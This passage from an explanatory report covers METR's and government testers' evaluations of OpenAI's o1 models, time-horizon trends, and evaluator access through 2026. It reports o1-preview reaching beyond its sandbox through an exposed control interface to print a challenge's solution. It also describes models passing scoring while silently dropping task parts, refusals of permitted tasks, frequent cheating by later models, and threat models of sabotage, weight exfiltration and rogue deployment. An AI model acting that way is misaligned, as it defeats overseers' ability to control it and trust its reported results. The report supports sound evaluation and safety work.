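| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 19 | 11 | −42% |
| o1-preview | 22 | 19 | −14% |
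| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 30 | 20 | −33% |
| o1 | 41 | 38 | −7% |

Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o matches the original version, and its other two figures are close to the revised one. The remaining one-minute difference for o1-preview may come from a correction METR made in March 2026. METR's fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

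In the original version, o1-preview led Claude by only three minutes, practically the same result as the September 2024 tie. The lead grew to about eight minutes when METR revised its method, so the larger gap should come from what changed between the two versions.

#### Tasks, software and scaffolds

METR changed much of the suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring programs had errors or agents could easily cheat. The horizons of the three non-reasoning models in the table fell by a third or more, while those of the o1 models fell much less. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it found that estimates fell for other old models and rose for recent ones. The new tasks may favor the kind of reasoning that o1-preview was good at.

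METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, which is open source and comes from the UK's AI institute. It had to test o1-preview on the new tasks in Vivaria because OpenAI was withdrawing the model. That may have helped o1-preview slightly, since GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks was 9 minutes in Vivaria and 6 in Inspect. But on the new tasks the gap was smaller, at 6 minutes and 5, and o1's horizon fell very little even though METR apparently tested it in Inspect. The software is therefore unlikely to account for much of the lead.

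The scaffolds give no reason to credit better elicitation. In the original time-horizon study, METR used a scaffold adapted to o1-preview and the plain one for Claude, as it had in September 2024 and for the same reasons. METR reported no new scaffold for o1-preview when it revised the estimates, yet the lead grew. The adapted scaffold may still have helped more on the new tasks.

Differences between model versions matter even less here, because the tie included the model that OpenAI released. METR spent much of its time in 2024 on an early checkpoint of o1-preview.

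#### How much ability the gap represents

The gap between 11 and 20 minutes also represents a smaller difference in ability than it seems to. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for models as they take humans longer. It found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a small improvement in ability can raise a model's time horizon a lot within that range. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

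According to METR's March 2026 analysis, the confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. For o1-preview that would be roughly 10 to 40 minutes, which includes Claude's estimate. Errors in the human times can matter as much. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But it would affect both models, so it casts more doubt on their horizons in minutes than on their ranking.

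In Epoch AI's other listings, o1-preview was clearly stronger than Claude at mathematics. It scored 82% to Claude's 52% on hard competition mathematics, and 31% to Claude's 7% on problems modeled on an American mathematics contest. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that require an agent to use tools, o1-preview scored 10% and Claude 18%. These results fit METR's September 2024 description of o1-preview as better at reasoning than at acting.

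### The joint American and British government test

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes had access to a version of o1 for a limited time before its release and tested it on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared o1 with four public models: o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Most of the agents used a simple one-command loop, like METR's plain scaffold. Their tools included a command line, Python and a file editor. For the hacking tasks, they also had programs that translate compiled software back into readable code.

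The institutes first tried their tests on a development set and adjusted the prompts after reading the results. They then ran the full tests, found that some problems remained, went back to the development set to reduce them, and ran everything again.

#### The same trouble with tools

Like METR, the institutes found that the early version of o1 had several problems calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They wrote that a version better optimized for tool use might do better on many of the tests.

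This supports METR's account because the institutes had built their own agents. If only METR had seen the problem, the design of its scaffold might have been the cause. Two more teams saw it using different software, so it is much more likely that the weakness was in the model, or at least in its early versions.

The institutes made smaller repairs than METR did, though. They kept the one-command loop and patched it, whereas METR's adapted agent had a planner, proposed several commands and used a rater.

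#### Results

For the hacking tests, US AISI used the 40 Cybench challenges, with some bugs fixed. Each model tried every challenge ten times and could write up to 100 messages per attempt. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and experts rated their difficulty. The best reference model in the table may differ from row to row.

| Test | Measure | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
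| US AISI, Cybench | Solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| US AISI, Cybench | Average success per attempt | 35% | 30% |
| UK AISI, "technical non-expert" level | Solved at least once in ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | Solved at least once in ten attempts | 46% | 46% |

On Cybench, o1 led by 10 percentage points, or four challenges out of 40. By the institutes' formula, the standard error of o1's score is about 8 points, so the lead could easily be due to the choice of challenges. On the British tests, o1 was level or behind. Overall, o1 was roughly as good at hacking as the best public models.

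The first two rows are also relevant to METR's belief that more computation would raise o1's score. With ten attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 45% of them. It would have solved almost 99% (1 − 0.65¹⁰) if every attempt at every challenge had an independent 35% chance of success. Instead, o1 succeeded on about 78% of its attempts at the challenges it could solve and failed every attempt at the rest. Repeated attempts helped much less on these challenges than on METR's research tasks, where an agent could keep the best of many partial improvements.

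US AISI tested software and AI development with MLAgentBench, a public set of machine-learning experiments for agents. UK AISI ran a separate set of agent tasks in reasoning, software and AI development. Of the institutes' tests, these are the closest in subject to METR's, but the institutes did not express results as human working time, so the results can't be used to check the two-hour figure directly.

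#### What the test can say about METR's result

METR had put the adapted o1 agent at about two hours and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) at about one. The institutes tested both models and found no comparable lead for o1 in hacking. Their result looks more like METR's result with the plain scaffold, where o1 scored slightly below Claude.

One possible explanation is the scaffold, since o1 may have needed more than a patched agent loop to show its advantage. Another is the subject matter, because hacking is only one of the areas in METR's suite and o1-preview had also done poorly on Cybench in Epoch AI's listing. Someone would have to run METR's adapted agent on the institutes' challenges to separate the two explanations.

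The institutes warned against using their comparisons to choose between models, and gave several reasons. They had spent much less on each task than a person's work would have cost, so their scores may understate what o1 could do with a larger budget. Users would probably find better techniques with more time. The scaffolds may have suited some models better than others, and the error bars don't include the effect of changing the agent's design.

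### Whether specialized scaffolds still raise METR's scores

METR now routinely chooses a scaffold for each model as part of testing. According to its time-horizons page, it first tries the model on a small development set, chooses among scaffolds such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and makes changes to remove spurious failures. It then runs each task in the main suite six times. A recent model's published horizon therefore reflects the kind of help that METR had to improvise for o1-preview.

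The move from Vivaria to Inspect produced some evidence of how much the surrounding software matters to newer models. METR ran five models in both systems on the old tasks, and three of them in both systems on the new ones. The horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
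| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria than in Inspect. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. On the new tasks, each model's horizon was nearly the same in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was a third longer in Inspect, but the difference in its scores was not statistically significant, which suggests that a horizon can change this much by chance.

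None of these changes comes close to the early o1's jump from slightly under one hour to two hours. The comparison is limited because both systems ran general-purpose scaffolds that were not specialized for a particular model. METR addressed this more directly in a separate trial of Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own products, and found no significant benefit for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

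On METR's own tasks, evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a specialized scaffold adds little once an evaluator has picked a suitable general-purpose one, most likely because developers now train their models to work as agents. But scaffolds considerably changed some recent models' scores on the GAIA assistant tasks and on short runs of circuit design, so an evaluator who moves to new kinds of work cannot assume that the choice of scaffold no longer matters.

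### The longest time horizons in 2026

By early 2026, the best models were reaching the limit of what METR's suite could measure, since it has no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Estimates that high depend heavily on a few tasks and on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to about 7 hours, almost entirely because this removed its excellent results on RE-Bench.

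Counterintuitively, failures on very easy tasks can inflate the estimated 50% horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

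In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure longer ones. Epoch AI lists 17 hours 25 minutes as the best score.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

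If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's figure is about 63 times o1's 38 minutes. That is six doublings in less than two years, or one about every four months, which fits the reported trend fairly well. The ratio is approximate because the suites differ. But most of this increase lies outside the range where longer tasks are barely harder for models, unlike the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

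The update also includes tasks that a program cannot easily score, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

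## What the results decided and how evaluators' access changed

OpenAI decided to release o1-preview and o1-mini under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks from its models. METR's results agreed with OpenAI's low rating for autonomy, and only a far more alarming result could have blocked the release under those rules. METR's pre-release tests are still about as short as in 2024, but AI companies now tell METR much more about the models.

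### The rule for releasing a model

The framework covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and weapons of mass destruction. In each category, a model's risk could be low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safety measures in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

OpenAI's Preparedness team linked the results of particular tests, which it called indicators, to possible risk levels. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these and decided the rating. When a result reached or approached a threshold, the group analyzed the data further before deciding, so a high score did not automatically change a rating.

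The group rated both models medium risk overall. It rated them medium for persuasion because their arguments were about as persuasive as human ones, and medium for weapons because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It rated them low for cyberattacks and autonomy. OpenAI had also tested research versions without the final safety training, and to be cautious it gave the versions with that training the same ratings.

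Autonomy therefore had little influence on the decision. Both models were already rated medium overall, the highest level at which OpenAI allowed a release, so raising autonomy from low to medium would not have changed the decision. The autonomy rating could have blocked the release only if the group had raised it two levels, to high.

### OpenAI's own tests of autonomy

Based on three sets of tests, OpenAI rated both models low on autonomy because it judged that neither was advanced enough at copying itself out of the company's control, improving itself or acquiring resources.

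One evaluation used 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from OpenAI's job interviews for research engineers. Another, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real problems from software projects, although technical trouble limited the o1 models to 477. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI ran this evaluation in Agentless, an open-source scaffold, to make up for the o1 models' lack of training with tools.

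| Model | Multiple-choice interview questions | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 33.2% |
| o1-mini, before safety training | 73.7% | 31.6% |
| o1-mini, after safety training | 77.3% | 35.8% |
| o1-preview, before safety training | 80.4% | 38.4% |
| o1-preview, after safety training (near-final) | 76.8% | 28.4% |

Both o1 models clearly beat GPT-4o on the interview questions. OpenAI did not conclude from this that the models could do research, because interview problems take about an hour, while real research takes a month to more than a year.

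On the software problems, the near-final o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, but the final version scored 41.4%, a rise of 13 points. OpenAI reported the difference and kept the low rating. It thought better prompts, more computation or fine-tuning would probably raise the scores. METR thought much the same about its own results.

The third set was the closest to METR's own work. OpenAI gave the models three main tasks that an AI system might have to do to survive on its own, and eight simpler ones that covered parts of them:

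- write a web server that sells access to a language model, using the Bitcoin network to check who may use it
- set up Mistral 7B, a model with downloadable weights, so that other programs can send it requests
- open an account with a cloud company and start a machine with a powerful GPU

The models did well on the simpler tasks but could not do the main ones. OpenAI's scoring program passed some attempts at the first two main tasks, but staff who read those runs found that the models had left out major parts without saying so, for example by using an easier model instead of Mistral 7B.

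Refusals also lowered o1-preview's scores on some of the simpler tasks. The model often refused to rebuild OpenAI's interface, which does not show that it lacked the skill. OpenAI reduced this problem by testing versions with and without safety training and reporting the better result.

An incident in the hacking tests is also relevant to autonomy. OpenAI had asked o1-preview to break into a program on another machine, but a fault had kept that machine from starting. The model scanned the network and found an interface for controlling all the test machines, which OpenAI had accidentally left open. It used this to start a new copy of the broken machine with a command that printed the solution. OpenAI considered the behavior harmless and similar to ordinary troubleshooting, but also saw elements of power seeking in it, since the model had gained more access when its original goal proved impossible.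 This one episode doesn't contradict the low rating, but the model was more resourceful in it than its failures on the main autonomy tasks would suggest.

### What METR's findings influenced

OpenAI published a summary of METR's findings, including the warning that the scores were probably too low. It also thanked its outside testers, including METR, for work that "informed our risk assessments". The public record contains no further evidence of METR's influence. OpenAI listed only its own three sets of tests under model autonomy and put METR's results in the system card's separate section on outside testing. It credited outside testers with helping to identify the medium risks, but those were persuasion and weapons, which METR had not tested.

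OpenAI did not disclose whether the Safety Advisory Group had METR's results when it set the autonomy rating, how much weight the group gave them, or whether it would have postponed the release to let METR continue. The final results could have reached OpenAI at most three days before the release. The outcome doesn't show whether METR's results influenced the decision either, because OpenAI's own results pointed to the same conclusion.

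METR did not approve the release, and OpenAI stated that taking part in the testing did not mean endorsing its plans or policies. A low risk rating is a stronger claim than METR made, since METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do. The rating and METR's finding are compatible if the threshold for medium risk was far above anything METR measured, which seems likely given how badly the models did on OpenAI's main autonomy tasks.

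### Whether a few days are enough

Some outside commentators thought METR's experience revealed a serious problem with pre-deployment evaluation. Evaluators test a model before release so that they can warn people if it passes a danger threshold. If they need weeks to learn how to test a new kind of model but have only days, the warning may come after release. METR's existing software gave o1-preview a misleadingly low score, and METR needed time to find out why. One commentator wondered why ten days weren't enough, since METR could presumably connect the model to that software and start.

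OpenAI could probably have given METR access earlier. Some outside testers had access to versions of the models starting in early August, about three weeks before METR received its first one. Those versions may have been less finished, but METR could have used the time to learn how the new models handled tools. Commentators also discussed a legal minimum testing period, with results going to officials who could block a release. A minimum would prevent the shortest tests, but evaluators need more time for less familiar models.

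The available evidence also gave good reasons to release o1-preview. Barnes felt comfortable below the level of an eight-hour day, which is about 14 times the roughly 35 minutes that METR's results implied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) was already public and did about as well. OpenAI kept control of the weights, so it could withdraw the models if users discovered something dangerous. Requiring certainty would prevent any release, because an evaluator can always try another scaffold.

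OpenAI gave a more general reason. It believed that releasing models step by step was the best way to involve everyone affected in the discussion about AI safety. This is an argument for gradual release, but it doesn't explain why METR needed to finish in two weeks.

The commentators' objection was stronger for later models than for o1-preview. With the early o1's two hours, the safety factor fell from 14 to 4, and it would have been only about 1.6 if every potentially fixable failure had been a success. With a margin that small, a few extra weeks of work on the scaffold could decide whether a model passes the threshold.

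### Risks that begin before release

Giving evaluators more time before release would still leave some risks unaddressed. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing a model just before release is probably necessary but not sufficient.

The usual approach treats AI models like cars, toys or medicines, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A manufacturer can test such a product shortly before selling it, because an unsold car harms nobody. METR thought powerful AI was more like a dangerous pathogen or nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before anyone puts it to use. A company that has a powerful model can endanger the public without ever releasing it, in several ways:

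- **Theft.** Somebody could steal the weights and use the model to do harm.
- **Misuse by employees.** A few people inside the company could use a powerful system in secret for their own purposes.
- **Unintended goals.** A model working inside the company could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters. This could happen even during training.

A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these. METR considered training harder to undo than release, because a company can take a model offline if customers misuse it, but the trained weights can be stolen even if the company never uses them.

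METR recommended that companies forecast what their next models will be able to do, and test for dangerous abilities at least before their own staff use a model widely. It also recommended that they secure the weights and monitor how people and AI agents use models internally. METR wanted companies to publish how they decide such questions and to protect whistleblowers better, because the public cannot prepare for abilities it doesn't know about. It acknowledged that openness sometimes conflicts with security, since a secret model is a less obvious target.

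These reasons apply to the o1 tests, but only weakly. OpenAI had versions of the models for at least five weeks before their release, but a model that can do about half an hour of human work is unlikely to sabotage its developer. A much more capable model would pose the same risks throughout the period before its first outside test.

### Reasoning and company answers in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI began to give METR information that it could not get by testing the model. In February OpenAI shared some of its internal results for GPT-4.5, and METR called this an early prototype of oversight in which outsiders verify a developer's own findings. METR thought GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, but it based this judgment mainly on its general understanding of what such models can and cannot do.

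OpenAI shared more with METR for GPT-5, which METR reported on in August 2025. METR used AI to review the model's chain of thought. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not doing badly on purpose, and also detected many cases of cheating. A low score alone cannot show whether a model is unable to do a task or is hiding its ability. The chain of thought can help distinguish the two if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2024, OpenAI showed ordinary ChatGPT users only a summary of o1's reasoning, and its account of METR's test does not make clear whether METR saw more.

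OpenAI also answered what METR called an assurance checklist, a set of questions meant to reveal whether the test results could be misleading. In November, for METR's similar evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI made assertions about the capabilities it expected, training pressures, elicitation and the tools available to the model. METR had lacked some information of this kind for o1.

METR had to rely on OpenAI to answer truthfully, and readers could not see all the answers. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from the GPT-5 report: details and wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI on August 1. He wrote that none of the removals affected METR's conclusions.

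### More information in about the same time

By 2026, METR was receiving much of what it had lacked with the o1 models. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI's help corresponds closely to the problems of 2024:

| Problem in 2024 | What OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| METR did much of its testing on early checkpoints | The final checkpoint |
| METR did not know the tool formats used in o1's training | A guide for outside testers on setting up Codex |
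| Refusals can make a model look less capable | A "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safety restrictions |
| A score does not explain why a model failed | The raw chain of thought |
| METR had little information from inside the company | Answers to a questionnaire, and reports of internal incidents |

This still did not produce a reliable measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating, and METR did not consider any of the resulting figures robust. METR based its conclusion about risk on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

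METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two had an informal understanding that this review was only for confidential information, and METR did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

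The time evaluators get with a model has changed much less than the information they receive. Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, the same number METR had with the first o1-preview checkpoint in 2024. For the Opus 5.5 evaluation, which METR (2026) reported on in September, it used five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR did not try to check whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so, as with o1-preview, it left the company to apply its rules to the evidence.

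METR may get more out of 10 days now because it depends less on its own tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also had 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible. It based its assessment primarily on background knowledge and on what Anthropic told it, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It used its own tests as a supplement. This approach uses a short period more efficiently, but it makes METR depend more on the company whose model it is evaluating.

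In 2024, METR lacked the time to find out how well the o1 models could do on its tasks. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June but could not establish an upper bound. More time alone would not have solved this, because METR needed more tasks that were hard enough.

Outside testing can also start earlier. METR (2026) wrote down its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, nearly seven weeks before it published them. Early testing gives a company more time to act on a bad result. But METR had an early snapshot, and testing one can miss later improvements, as it could with o1.

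### Assessing companies as well as models

METR's work on GPT-5 inspired it to extend risk assessment across the industry, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). The result was the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission.

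This approach addresses part of METR's objection from January 2025. METR examined each company over a fixed period, from February 16 to March 16, whether or not the company was about to release anything, so it could examine risks from models the public had never seen. It intended to repeat the exercise. The report came out in May, about two months after the period ended, so it could describe internal risks but not prevent those that already existed.

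Deeper access also helped METR set an upper bound on the risk. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the breadth of the evidence let METR do this without the caveats of its earlier projects. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Because this conclusion depends on the companies' safeguards as well as the models' capabilities, METR did not have to find each model's best possible score first.

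Some of the evidence required METR staff to work inside a company. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and in October 2026 METR reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research. Both tests found new vulnerabilities that METR could not have found by sending tasks to a model through an API.

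The companies could not veto the Frontier Risk Report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement over earlier agreements. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and they could remove or anonymize non-public details. METR mentioned such removals only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that its need for good relationships affected its decisions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. One reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. The voluntary terms support that view, since a company could have withdrawn with little loss to itself and deprived METR of its evidence.

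METR carried out a second exercise between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information than its test of Mythos 5.2, and METR refers readers of that test to the assessment for a broader understanding. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind them.
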